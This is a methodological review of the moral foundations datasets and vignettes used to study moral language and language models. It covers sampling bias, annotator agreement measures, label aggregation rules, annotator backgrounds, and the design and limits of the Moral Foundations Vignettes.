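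Another new label, "thin morality", is for comments that make a moral judgment without showing which foundation it rests on, such as "What he did was just wrong." An annotator who chose it could not also choose a foundation. The Twitter annotators did not have this label, so they had to assign such a tweet a foundation or call it nonmoral. Later users of the corpora often ignore the distinction between thin morality and nonmoral text. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, which trains a classifier on the two corpora, and *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) both treat thin morality as the absence of every foundation. When they score a single foundation, "What he did was just wrong" therefore counts the same as a nonmoral comment.

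Annotators also recorded whether a comment expressed its moral concern explicitly or implicitly, and how confident they were in the label. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MFRC* lists six fields in the public release: text, subreddit, topic group, annotator, annotation and confidence. None of them records whether the concern was explicit or implicit. That information would be very useful for testing dictionaries, which ought to do much better on explicit comments.

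The annotators did not read the post a comment was replying to. "She deserved better than that" might be about a woman whose employer underpaid her or one whose husband left her, and an annotator can't tell which from the comment alone. But the missing context makes the labels fairer to compare with a language model's activations, because researchers usually give the model only the comment too.

Some definitions also changed between the corpora. The Twitter corpus pairs Fairness with the vice "cheating", while the Reddit definitions list cheating as a vice of Loyalty, along with abandonment and treason. The Mformer paper finds the definitions consistent enough to merge the two corpora, and for most comments they probably are. But a comment about a cheating husband belongs under Loyalty by the Reddit definitions, while a Twitter annotator could reasonably have chosen Fairness, Loyalty or both.

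### Label counts and ordinary speech

The Twitter team set a quota of 500 tweets for each virtue and vice in each topic, however common or rare it was. If only one in ten thousand tweets about a hurricane concerned Purity, a random sample of 5,000 would probably contain one or none. The team instead reserved 1,000 places for the tweets closest to Purity's seed words, 500 for the virtue and 500 for the vice. The number of Purity labels in the corpus therefore depends on the quota and on how often DDR was right, and does not measure how often people on Twitter talk about Purity.

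Half of each topic group in the Reddit corpus came from comments above the 95th percentile of DDR scores, and half came from below it. A comment in the top 5% was therefore 19 times as likely to be chosen as one below it. If annotators found moral content in 60% of the high-scoring half and 20% of the other half, 40% of the sample would have moral content, compared with only 22% of the pool it came from (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20%).

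Researchers could correct for this by giving the high-scoring comments less weight, but they would need the full pool of comments to recalculate the cut-off, because the release doesn't record each comment's DDR score or which half it came from. Even then, the result would describe only those 12 subreddits after filtering.

The Mformer paper reports that 35.9% of the tweets in the Twitter corpus carry a Fairness label, but nobody knows the figure for ordinary tweets. This matters when someone wants a human baseline for a language model. If a chatbot expressed Fairness in 10% of its answers, that would not show that it was less concerned with fairness than people on Twitter.

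Comparisons between topics are a little safer, because each topic had the same quotas. They show how unevenly topics carry the foundations:

| Label | All Lives Matter | Black Lives Matter | Baltimore | Election | #MeToo | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, virtue | 456 | 321 | 171 | 398 | 206 | 11 |
| Care, vice | 735 | 1,037 | 244 | 588 | 433 | 195 |
| Fairness, virtue | 515 | 522 | 133 | 560 | 391 | 10 |
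| Fairness, vice | 505 | 876 | 519 | 620 | 685 | 80 |
| Loyalty, virtue | 244 | 523 | 373 | 207 | 322 | 47 |
| Loyalty, vice | 40 | 169 | 621 | 128 | 366 | 52 |
| Authority, virtue | 244 | 276 | 17 | 169 | 415 | 29 |
| Authority, vice | 91 | 303 | 257 | 165 | 874 | 13 |
| Purity, virtue | 81 | 108 | 40 | 409 | 173 | 6 |
| Purity, vice | 122 | 186 | 28 | 138 | 941 | 106 |

The virtue side of Purity has 409 tweets in the election set and 6 in the hate speech set. The whole Reddit corpus has only 323 Purity comments, compared with 10,220 that the team counts as nonmoral.

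The table leaves out Hurricane Sandy because its published counts look wrong. They include no tweets for Authority's vice and 971 for Loyalty's vice, more than the 790 for Care's virtue, and a storm producing more talk of betrayal than of care would be strange. If the figures slipped down a row when someone prepared the table, Care's virtue would have 971 tweets and Loyalty's vice 145, which is far more plausible. Hoover and colleagues also use this column to show how topics differ, comparing Purity's vice in the Sandy and All Lives Matter tweets. Anyone who needs the Sandy counts would be safer recounting them from the released labels.

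The uneven counts make it harder to identify a moral foundation in a model's activations. In the table, 62% of the tweets labeled with Purity's vice are from the #MeToo set, and half of those labeled with its virtue are from the election set. A direction that separates Purity tweets from the rest could therefore be tracking sexual misconduct or the 2016 campaign. Testing the direction within one topic at a time would help rule this out, but the hate speech set has too few examples for most foundations.

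### The same words on both sides

Researchers used DDR to select many of the texts, so neither corpus is independent of the word lists later tested on it. Hoover and colleagues sampled tweets with DDR and then reported how well DDR classified them, using seed words from the DDR developers' study.

The coding guides create a second link between the corpora and the dictionaries. The Twitter guide gives annotators a few words per label as anchors, such as "save, defend, protect, compassion" for the virtue side of Care. At least six of its anchors ("compassion", "harm", "kill", "justice", "chaos" and "sacred") are also on the matching lists in MFD 2.0. The Reddit guide also gives example words for each foundation. Some overlap is unavoidable, since it would be hard to explain Care without a word like "harm". Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California also co-authored both corpora,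 as well as DDR and MFD 2.0.

The corpora make word-based methods look better in some ways and worse in others. They make them look better by leaving out much of what the methods would miss. "He drove off with the kids and left her at the station" describes abandonment without any word close in meaning to "betray". A comment like that is unlikely to score high on DDR, so it gets into the Reddit corpus mainly through the lower half, and into the Twitter corpus mainly through the 500 tweets near zero. Recall measured on either corpus is therefore probably too high.

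On the other hand, the sampling fills the corpora with texts that resemble moral language but aren't moral. The hate speech set has 4,961 tweets. At most 500 came from the group near zero, so at least 4,461 were among the top scorers for some virtue or vice. Annotators marked 4,452 of the 4,961 as nonmoral. Even if those include 500 tweets from the group near zero, annotators found no moral content in the other 3,952, which is 89% of the top scorers. The word vectors for insults probably lie close to those for seed words about vice. Because DDR has already scored all the top scorers highly, separating the moral tweets among them from the rest is harder than picking moral tweets out of a random stream. This may be part of why DDR did worse than plain word lists on four of the five foundations.

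The overlap matters more when researchers use a corpus and a dictionary as two separate checks on the same result. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) check their foundation directions against the Reddit corpus and their sparse autoencoder features against the words in MFD 2.0. If both checks succeed, it may be partly because high-scoring comments contain many of the dictionary's words. Repeating the Reddit check on comments with no MFD 2.0 words would show how much of the result depends on those words.

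### Why the sizes differ

Papers disagree about the size of the Reddit corpus. Trager and colleagues report 16,123 comments, with 6,489 about French politics and about 4,800 in each of the other two groups. Zangari and colleagues repeat that total. The Mformer paper and Skórski and Landowska both report 17,886, based on the released data. Yu and colleagues describe the full corpus as "61.2K posts".

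The largest figure almost certainly counts annotations. In the paper that introduced the corpus, a table shows that 10,215 comments had three annotators, 7,554 had four and 52 had five. That makes 17,821 comments, close to the released number and well above the 16,123 in the text. The number of annotations is

10,215 × 3 + 7,554 × 4 + 52 × 5 = 61,121

which is very near 61.2K. The fields on the dataset card fit this explanation. Each row has one annotator and one confidence rating, so a comment with four annotators takes up four rows, and someone who counts rows will get the number of annotations. The same calculation for the Twitter corpus would turn about 35,000 tweets into nearly 125,000.

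The difference could affect results. To get unambiguous examples, Yu and colleagues keep only comments with a single label and high confidence. If they applied this filter to individual rows, a comment that one annotator confidently labeled Care and another confidently labeled Authority would pass twice, once as a clear case of each. Grouping the rows by comment before filtering avoids this.

The gap between 16,123 and 17,886 comments is harder to explain. Extra comments alone can't account for it, because Skórski and Landowska count only 3,984 about French politics, some 2,500 fewer than the original paper. Their Twitter counts also differ, with between 4,985 and 4,995 tweets per topic, whereas the original topics range from 4,424 to 5,593. Researchers who need topic totals should count them in the copy they use and report which copy it was.

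The Twitter discrepancy is smaller. Hoover and colleagues report 35,108 tweets, but the release has 34,987 unique ones. The topic sizes in their description of the data also add up to 34,987, so that number is probably right. The hate speech set has 4,873 tweets in that description but 4,961 in the label counts.

The method of combining the annotators' labels changes the corpora more than any of these differences in size. Trager and colleagues count 323 Purity comments on Reddit. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* accepts a label if even one annotator chose it, which raises the count to about 1,750, or 9.8% of the comments.

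## What annotator disagreement does to a label

The number of Purity comments on Reddit depends heavily on the rule for combining labels because the annotators often disagreed. For roughly four out of five comments that at least one annotator marked as Purity, most of the annotators who read the comment did not. Anyone who uses the corpora has to decide how to handle such comments, and the published agreement figures make them easy to overlook.

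### Kappa and PABAK

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 texts. Each marks 20 of them as Purity, and they agree on 4.

| | Second annotator: Purity | Second annotator: not Purity |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: Purity | 4 | 16 |
| First annotator: not Purity | 16 | 964 |

They gave the same answer on 968 texts, so their observed agreement, *pₒ*, is .968. Nearly all of that comes from texts that neither of them marked. Two people who each marked 20 texts at random would also agree most of the time:

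*pₑ* = (.02 × .02) + (.98 × .98) = .9608

**Kappa** measures how far the annotators got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

*kappa* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) = .0072 / .0392 ≈ .18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. **PABAK**, short for prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, uses the same formula but sets chance agreement to .5, as if both annotators gave the label to half of the texts:

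*PABAK* = 2*pₒ* − 1 ≈ .94

Kappa therefore looks poor and PABAK looks excellent for the same 1,000 texts. Even if the two annotators had never both labeled the same text Purity, PABAK would still be .92.

Kappa falls when a label is rare, even if the annotators are just as careful. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that they were careless, which is a good reason to want another measure. Suppose each of two annotators catches 80% of the texts that really concern Purity and wrongly marks 5% of the rest, and their errors are independent. Kappa is about .58 if half the texts concern Purity, but about .18 if 2% do.

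It is much better evidence that the labels are unreliable. In the 2% case, each annotator marks about 65 of every 1,000 texts as Purity, but only 16 of those concern Purity. PABAK is .80 in this case, which does not indicate a problem.

Two annotators with a high PABAK will usually give the same answer about a text picked at random, but their Purity labels may still be unreliable. The chance that a second annotator confirms the first one's Purity label is a more useful measure of that reliability. In the original example, it is 4 out of 20, or 20%, which is also the F1 of one annotator scored against the other.

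### Agreement in the two corpora

Hoover and colleagues report both measures for each label and topic in the Twitter corpus, using versions that handle more than two annotators. They also include a column for the whole corpus, but its 24 entries all match the Hurricane Sandy column and can't be right for the whole corpus. A pooled PABAK is an average of the topics' figures, so it can't be .62 for the nonmoral label when Sandy's figure is .62 and the other six topics range from .16 to .58. Only the figures for single topics are safe to quote.

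| Topic | Purity vice, kappa | Purity vice, PABAK | Nonmoral, kappa | Nonmoral, PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | .19 | .87 | .02 | .16 |
| Black Lives Matter | .27 | .88 | .32 | .42 |
| Baltimore | .11 | .94 | .57 | .58 |
| Election | .22 | .90 | .29 | .29 |
| Hurricane Sandy | .19 | .89 | .33 | .62 |
| #MeToo | .28 | .52 | .36 | .49 |
| Hate speech | .07 | .80 | .21 | .34 |

For the Purity vice label, the Baltimore tweets have the highest PABAK and the #MeToo tweets the lowest, but the #MeToo tweets have the highest kappa. The label is very rare in the Baltimore tweets (28 of 5,593) and common in the #MeToo ones (941 of 4,891), so PABAK here mostly reflects how rare the label is. Calculating from each corpus's PABAK and kappa, when one annotator gave a tweet this label, the chance that another did too was about 43% for #MeToo and about 13% for Baltimore.

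Hoover and colleagues conclude that agreement is reasonably high after adjusting for prevalence and bias. That holds for tweets in general, but no one would label most of them Purity, so high overall agreement doesn't show that annotators agree on which tweets do belong in that category.

Agreement in the nonmoral columns is more worrying, because annotators first had to decide whether a tweet had any moral content. On the All Lives Matter tweets, they agreed on this barely more often than chance. The nonmoral label is common in those tweets, so rarity can't explain the low agreement.

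One of the odd Sandy counts, the zero published for Authority's vice, is almost certainly a mistake. Every Sandy tweet had three annotators, so a count of zero would mean that no two of them ever chose that label for the same tweet. Kappa would then be below zero, but it is .24 in the agreement table.

*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* reports the same pattern, with mostly low kappas and medium to high PABAKs. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) calculated a third measure for the Twitter corpus, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can be used when annotators saw different tweets. Agreement was low to moderate, and noticeably lower on Authority, Loyalty and Purity than on Care and Fairness.

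### Turning several labels into one

A classifier or probe usually needs one answer per text, so researchers apply an aggregation rule. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* gives the example of a tweet warning that someone is engineering a race war in America. Its three annotators chose {harm}, {care, fairness} and {harm}. If harm and care both count as Care, all three chose Care and one also chose Fairness. A majority rule then labels the tweet Care, while an "any annotator" rule labels it Care and Fairness.

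The label also depends on whether researchers merge virtue and vice before or after the vote. If one annotator chooses harm, another chooses care and the third chooses nonmoral, merging first gives Care a two-to-one majority, while voting first gives no label a majority.

Both corpus papers use what they call a majority vote, but they accept a label if at least half of the annotators chose it. With four annotators, two are enough, so a tweet can be labeled both nonmoral and Purity if two annotators chose each.

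Such ties made up 61% of the moral labels that passed the vote on election tweets with an even number of annotators. The shares were 63% for #MeToo, 70% for Baltimore, 54% for Black Lives Matter and 52% for All Lives Matter. The last three shares cover few labels, because most tweets in those sets had an odd number of annotators, while most election tweets had four. A strict majority rule would remove about 1,800 of the election set's 3,382 moral labels (53%), but only about 4% of those in the Black Lives Matter set and none in the Sandy set.

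Differences in the number of annotators make comparisons between topics less reliable. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of marking a certain kind of tweet as Loyalty, and a tweet gets the label when at least half of its annotators mark it. About 22% of those tweets get the label with three annotators, 35% with four and 16% with five. If election tweets had four annotators each and Black Lives Matter tweets had five, the election set could have twice as many Loyalty labels even if the tweets were equally likely to be marked as Loyalty.

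The Mformer paper uses the "any annotator" rule. On Twitter this gives 22.3% of tweets a Purity label, compared with at most 9% under the corpus's own rule. The Reddit counts show how unevenly the foundations grow:

| Foundation | At least half of annotators | Any annotator | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2,032 | about 4,740 | 2.3 times |
| Authority | 1,047 | about 3,430 | 3.3 times |
| Loyalty | 598 | about 1,990 | 3.3 times |
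| Purity | 323 | about 1,750 | 5.4 times |

The Mformer paper defends its choice by arguing that moral judgments are intuitive, so annotators are more likely to miss a foundation than to see one that isn't there. A majority vote would also leave far fewer examples to train on.

The second reason is fair, but the first doesn't work for rare labels. The annotators from before miss 20% of real Purity texts and wrongly mark 5% of the others. If three of them read 1,000 texts, of which 20 concern Purity, the "any annotator" rule labels about 160 texts, including all or nearly all of the 20 real ones. A majority vote labels about 25, of which 18 are right. An annotator is four times as likely to miss a Purity text as to wrongly mark any other text, but false marks still outnumber misses because 980 of the texts don't concern Purity.

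Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, instead give each text only the label that the most annotators chose, and break ties at random. One of their examples is a tweet saying that the police beat Freddie Gray, who was unarmed, and that he died that day. Two annotators each chose harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral, and one each chose authority and subversion. Their rule picks one of the first four labels at random. The at-least-half rule accepts all four if the tweet had four annotators and none if it had five. The "any annotator" rule gives the tweet every foundation except Purity.

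### Who the annotators were

If people disagree about what a tweet expresses, it matters who labels it. The 13 undergraduate annotators that Hoover and colleagues describe all attended the University of Southern California. Ten called themselves liberal to some degree, one moderate and two conservative to some degree. After labelling the tweets, they filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 5. They averaged 3.67 for Care and 3.55 for Fairness, but 1.96 for Authority, 1.86 for Loyalty and 1.46 for Purity.

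Most of the annotators who labelled tweets for Purity did not care much about Purity themselves. They could still have labelled it well, since an atheist can recognise a prayer, but they may have missed appeals that a religious reader would notice, or labelled conventional religious phrases as Purity when such a reader would not. A high PABAK can't rule this out, because annotators with similar backgrounds can make the same mistakes.

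Ren and colleagues count 23 annotators in the Twitter data, but the description covers 13. If their count is right, the published politics and questionnaire scores leave out ten of the people who labeled the corpus.

The Reddit annotators were also students, with two months of training. They leaned liberal, and their family incomes were above the American average. The corpus team chose its five main annotators from the original 27 for their commitment and for how well they agreed with others. Choosing them this way was sensible for getting consistent labels, but it makes the agreement figures a poor guide to how well ordinary trained readers agree, because someone who often saw Loyalty where the rest saw nothing was less likely to be chosen.

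Crowdsourcing gives a larger group of annotators, but not necessarily a balanced one. The eMFD's weights come from passages highlighted by 557 Americans, of whom 69% were Democrats and 22% Republicans, even though the researchers had tried to match the population.

Balancing annotators by age and gender would probably not ensure that their moral views vary. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge cancelling, gave its annotators the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and found no significant relationship between their scores and their gender, age or role in the debate. A researcher who wants that variety has to measure moral views directly.

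### Whether training helps

One response to disagreement is to train annotators better. Weber, Mangus and colleagues (2018), in *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*, tested this by having three groups of students name the most prominent foundation in news articles. The best-trained group, 19 honours students, took a seminar on the theory and trained for about two and a half hours a week. Pairs of them reached a mean kappa of .20. Three research assistants who had an hour of online training and weekly meetings reached .15, and 225 students who had only the online hour averaged .13.

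Months of training therefore brought an improvement of about .07, and even the best group stayed far below the usual standards. The groups also differed in motivation, so training may not explain all of that small gain.

Earlier studies reported agreement of .7 or higher on similar tasks, but Weber and colleagues suspect that some of those figures came from procedures that made coders less independent. If annotators meet every week to settle their differences, they can learn what the group will say about a text without becoming better at reading it. The Twitter coding guide similarly advises stopping training before it starts to "fabricate" agreement by teaching people to suppress their own judgment.

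Weber and colleagues also looked for what predicted agreement across nearly 10,000 pairs of coders. Pairs agreed less on articles with a more varied vocabulary, and more when they were confident or had similar political attitudes. But all the predictors together explained only 5.6% of the variation in agreement, so politics influences these labels only slightly.

Weber and colleagues then gave a large crowd brief training and a simpler task, the highlighting that later supplied the eMFD's weights, and they report acceptable agreement. They changed the task and the agreement measure along with the training, so the result can't show that less training helped. In a news article from UC Santa Barbara, Weber argues that too much training can be counterproductive because it makes coders deliberate over what should be intuitive. His comparison of the three groups doesn't support that, since coders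 in the best-trained group agreed with each other slightly more than those in the other groups did.

### Disagreement as noise

If training can't remove the disagreement, researchers can try to remove the texts or labels that cause it. Mokhberian and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, which they call noise audits.

The first uses entropy, a measure of how widely a text's labels are spread. If *P* is each label's share of all the marks on a text,

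*entropy* = −Σ *P* log *P*

Entropy is zero when every annotator chooses the same single label, and it rises as their choices spread over more labels. The audit discards the texts with the highest entropy.

When annotators can choose several labels, entropy can be high even if they agree perfectly. If all three annotators mark a tweet as both care and fairness, each label has half the marks, and the entropy is 1 bit. That is the same as for a tweet that one annotator marks only as care and another only as fairness. Discarding high-entropy texts therefore also discards texts that clearly express more than one foundation.

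The second audit examines each annotator's label separately. A language model turns every text into a vector, and the program calculates *a*, the average distance from a text to the others with the same label, and *b*, the average distance to the texts of the closest different label:

*silhouette* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

An annotator's label gets a low score if the text looks more like texts with a different label. The audit drops that label but can keep other annotators' labels for the same text.

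Dropping low-silhouette labels improved a classifier on Twitter, Reddit and news data, while dropping the same amount at random did not. Dropping high-entropy texts clearly helped only on Twitter. It made little difference on Reddit and none on the news data. The news data are the articles that readers marked up for the eMFD, and many of their passages had only a single highlight.

These results are weaker than they seem because the researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which removed the hard cases from both. The silhouette audit in particular keeps labels that match those of the text's nearest neighbours, and these are the easiest for a text classifier to predict. To show that cleaning produces a better classifier, the researchers would need to clean only the training set and leave the test set unfiltered.

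Some labels are plainly mistakes, though. Mokhberian and colleagues cite the slogan "no justice, no peace", which annotators had marked as degradation and nonmoral. Degradation is the vice side of Purity, and it is hard to see what personal moral outlook would make the slogan about Purity. The Reddit coding guide later relabelled a tweet quoting the same slogan from nonmoral, its label in the Twitter corpus, to Proportionality.

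Mokhberian and colleagues give another example, a tweet by someone happy that six police officers have been arrested over Freddie Gray's death. They think its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police. Discarding the tweet would make the data cleaner by removing a disagreement that also exists outside the data. They recognise this risk and suggest checking that filtering doesn't mainly remove the labels of one group of annotators.

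### Disagreement as information about people

Ren and colleagues instead tried to predict each annotator's labels. They started with BERT, an older language model that researchers often train as a text classifier, and added a layer with separate settings for each annotator. For each foundation, the model predicts whether a given annotator will mark a tweet as virtue, vice or neither.

In the simple version, BERT produces three scores for a tweet, and the layer adds three numbers specific to the annotator. Someone who rarely marks Purity gets a higher number for "neither" for every tweet. In the full version, each annotator has a separate set of weights, so the model can represent two people reacting differently to the same features of a text.

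| Foundation | BERT alone | Simple version | Full version | Gain, full version over BERT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The figures are F1 scores averaged over the three possible answers and multiplied by 100. Ren and colleagues call the full version's average gain a 10.2% improvement in accuracy, but it is a gain of 10.2 F1 points. The test tweets were new to the model, so it had learned something about how each person labels, not just memorised the answers.

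Knowing who the annotator was improved performance, so the disagreement isn't pure noise. But annotators can differ consistently without having different moral perspectives. Some may need stronger evidence before they mark anything. The simple version performed about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced its learned numbers with how often each annotator used each label, so most of its 4.2-point gain seems to come from how freely people use a label. General caution isn't the whole explanation, because two annotators who leaned the same way on Care leaned in opposite directions on Fairness.

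The full version's extra gain could reflect differences in how people read particular texts, but it could also come partly from the topics. Different groups of annotators labelled different sets of tweets, so the model could partly infer a tweet's topic from the annotator's identity, and Purity is much more common in some topics than in others. Giving plain BERT the topic as well would show how much of the gain comes from topic information.

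The full version did worse than plain BERT at predicting each tweet's combined label. For that test, the researchers averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators, most of whom had never labelled tweets on that topic. A model of individual annotators is therefore not much use yet for anyone who needs one label per text. Its results are more useful as a warning that a classifier can match the combined labels well and still predict individual annotators poorly.

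The evidence for personal differences is weaker on Reddit. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* compared two ways of getting language models to predict an annotator's labels, by showing them examples of that person's labels or by giving them definitions from the coding guide. The better method depended on the model and the measure, and the paper calls the result inconclusive. Its annotators had all passed the same reliability screening, which may have left fewer personal differences to learn.

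Having the same annotators label some of the texts again a few months later would directly test whether their labels reflect consistent readings. If someone marks an unusual tweet as Purity both times, that is probably how they read it. If they choose Purity the first time and nonmoral the second, a model of their perspective on that tweet would be fitted to a guess.

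## Vignettes written to violate one foundation at a time

Vignette writers choose a foundation first, then test whether readers identify it in the finished vignette. Annotators of the tweets and Reddit comments had to work out which foundation applied to text that wasn't written to illustrate one.

The standard set is the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 132 items that Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues published in *Moral foundations vignettes* (2015). The team wanted the items to work in brain-scanning experiments, where a sentence's length and complexity can change the measured activity regardless of its moral content. A language model's activations also vary with length and wording, so controlling for both is useful to people who study models.

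### The rules for writing an item

Every item opens with "You see" and describes something another person does, in 14 to 17 words. The team kept to events that could happen in everyday life, avoided overt politics, and tried to remove anything that might bring in a second foundation. For Care, they wrote mainly about strangers, because harm within a group can look like betrayal. They also avoided hierarchies, because people in early tests tended to see harm by a superior as a Liberty violation and harm to a superior as an Authority violation. The final set doesn't always follow these rules. In one Care item, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler.

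The table paraphrases one item of each kind. The last column gives the average published rating for all items of that kind, on a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

| Kind | Items | Example | Raters who gave the intended answer for the example | Mean wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32 | A driver steers at a squirrel on purpose. | 87% | 2.8 |
| Fairness | 17 | A professor marks a student down out of dislike. | 93% | 2.8 |
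| Loyalty | 16 | An employee laughs with rival firms about his own company's bad year. | 84% | 2.0 |
| Authority | 17 | A woman stays in her seat when the judge comes in. | 80% | 2.3 |
| Purity | 17 | A mortuary worker eats pizza off a corpse. | 73% | 2.8 |
| Liberty | 17 | A man tells his fiancée to change to his political party. | 90% | 2.6 |
| Social norm | 16 | A man pours water on his breakfast cereal. | 94% | 0.2 |

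Keeping the foundations apart made several of them narrower than they are in the theory. The Fairness items are about cheating and taking more than one's share. The team left out unfairness involving race, gender or structural inequality because items about it would have measured political attitudes. But much of what people tweet about fairness under a Black Lives Matter hashtag concerns this kind of unfairness. The omission probably explains why Fairness judgments on the vignettes had no clear relationship with politics, while liberals scored higher on Fairness in the questionnaire.

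The Purity items all involve physical disgust, and roughly half are about sex. Clifford and colleagues avoided sacred objects because a flag or a cross may be sacred for reasons that belong to another foundation, so a tourist washing his boots in a church font would not qualify as a Purity item. They classed the two items about rudeness during a sermon under Authority. A researcher who tests a vignette-based measure of Purity on religious tweets is therefore checking whether disgust at bodily acts generalises to reverence.

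The social-norm items describe behaviour that is odd but not wrong, such as lifting weights in business clothes. They stop respondents from expecting a transgression every time, and they give researchers a comparison text in the same format. They are an imperfect control because all but one of the 16 describe a person acting alone (the exception answers the phone with "goodbye"), while most of the moral items involve a second person or an animal. Differences in how a brain or a model responds to the two groups could therefore be partly due to the presence of another person or an animal.

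### Raters and the factor analysis

The team tested the items in three rounds on 616 people aged 18 to 40, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. About 30 people read each item, rated how wrong the act was, and then either picked the main reason from a list of six foundations or said that it wasn't wrong. An item stayed in the set if at least 60% picked the intended foundation and no other single foundation reached 20%. The team dropped or rewrote items that failed and tested the new versions in the next round.

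With 30 raters, the 60% cut-off is 18 people, and the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Some items close to the cut-off were probably included only because of which raters happened to be sampled.

The 20% limit also doesn't cover people who saw nothing wrong. One Loyalty item, in which a coach's wife runs a bake sale for the rival team, passed with 65% choosing Loyalty, although 29% said that it wasn't wrong at all. Few people thought that the Loyalty items violated another foundation, but an average of 18% said that they weren't wrong at all, compared with under 4% for the Fairness items.

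Raters could pick only one reason, so their answers can't show that an item violates only one foundation. A rater who thinks throwing a cat across a room is mainly cruel but also slightly degrading can record only the cruelty.

Clifford and colleagues then asked a new sample of 510 people to judge all 132 items, and removed 94 who failed attention checks. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that the same people tend to judge harshly or leniently. An item's loading measures how strongly it is related to a group, with zero meaning no connection. The team counted an item as part of a group if its loading was at least .3.

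The factors mostly matched the theory. All 17 Authority items and all 16 Loyalty items loaded on their own factors, as did 14 of the 17 for Fairness and 14 of the 17 for Purity. The Care items split into two factors, one with all 16 items about hurt feelings and the other with the nine about animals and three of the seven about physical harm to people. Only 11 of the 17 Liberty items loaded together, and those that loaded strongly were about parents controlling children or men controlling their wives and girlfriends. Items about coercion by bosses and teachers didn't fit the pattern.

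This test is harder to pass than the first, because people can agree that an act violates a foundation without judging it the way they judge other violations of that foundation. A teenager who urinates in a crowded wave pool violates Purity according to 84% of raters, and 77% said the same of one who secretly uses a stranger's toothbrush, but these vignettes had loadings of only .13 and .11 on the Purity factor. Purity supposedly evolved to protect people from catching diseases from each other, and these two vignettes come about as close to that problem as any in the set. Similarly, 90% of raters called it a Fairness violation when a manager takes half the doughnuts, but people's judgments of him were more closely related to their judgments of Authority items (.41) than of Fairness items (.14).

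Clifford and colleagues recommend a set of 90 items that passed both tests. Researchers who use all 132 rely on the raters' labels alone for the other 42.

### Vignettes compared with tweets

For work on language models, the greatest advantage of the vignettes may be that they were chosen without a word list. The team also kept the words it used to describe the foundations out of the vignettes, with one slip ("cheating"). A measure that detects betrayal in an item about a bake sale must be responding to the situation, since the sentence contains no word like "betray". It is much harder to rule out that a measure just detects moral vocabulary when it is tested on the Twitter and Reddit corpora, which DDR helped to select.

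Vignettes also have a known intended answer and nearly the same form, so a researcher can compare Loyalty with Care without also comparing tweets about elections with tweets about hurricanes. But they are matched in length and grammar, not in severity. Loyalty violations have an average wrongness rating of 2.0 and Purity violations 2.8, so a measure that separates the two might be separating mild offences from serious ones. A researcher could pick items with similar ratings, but that would leave even fewer to use.

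The set contains only violations, with no positive acts such as rescuing a dog or standing by a friend. Anything built from the Care items therefore captures harm and may not detect kindness.

The vignettes are also worded unlike what people normally write. "Anyone who crosses the picket line is a traitor" takes a side, whereas a vignette on the same subject would report that a worker walks past the pickets and leave the judgment to the reader. A measure developed on reports of acts has to generalize considerably to work on opinions about them.

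Real moral conflicts usually involve more than one foundation, but the selection rules exclude such cases. *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation* describes a later collection of 390 episodes that partly addresses both this gap and the focus on violations. It includes people doing the right thing as well as violations and emotional but morally neutral behaviour. Participants recruited through Yahoo's Japanese crowdsourcing service, at least 100 per episode by design, rated each episode's relevance to all five foundations from 0 to 100%. An episode can therefore be rated 80% relevant to Care and 60% relevant to Authority, whereas a single forced choice would record only one foundation.

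Finally, the items assume an American reader. Six of the 16 Loyalty items mention the United States or Americans. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study in Poland, replaced a US ambassador who jokes in Great Britain about Americans' stupidity with a Polish ambassador in Germany. The original item would have tested whether Poles mind disloyalty to another country. A language model has no obvious country of its own, so its Loyalty scores on these items are hard to interpret.

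### Putting vignettes to models as test questions

A researcher can give a model both the questionnaire and the vignettes and check whether the principles it states match its judgments of particular acts. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now several generations old, in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* They found a gap between the models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments and called it hypocrisy.

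People's questionnaire scores also match their vignette judgments only loosely. Clifford and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the judgments. The scale for the same foundation was always the best predictor, but a person who scored one standard deviation higher on it judged the matching vignettes only .24 to .47 standard deviations more harshly, with the other scales held constant. Many people who say that loyalty matters a great deal judge disloyalty in a vignette fairly mildly. A mismatch between a model's questionnaire answers and its vignette judgments is therefore worth calling hypocrisy only if it is larger than the mismatch in a typical person.

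Even that comparison is awkward because the human figures describe how hundreds of people differ from each other, while one model under one prompt provides a single set of scores. Researchers can get more answers by varying the prompt or the random seed, but they are then measuring one system repeatedly rather than a population.

The vignettes' uneven severity also means that a model's mean ratings can differ between foundations even when it has no distinctive profile. A model that gave every item exactly the average human rating would have a mean of 2.8 for Purity and 2.0 for Loyalty, which could be misread as greater concern for purity. Subtracting the average human rating from the model's rating for each item avoids this mistake. The pairwise format that Blumenau and Lauderdale used with people doesn't avoid it unless the researcher also compares the model's choices with human ones.

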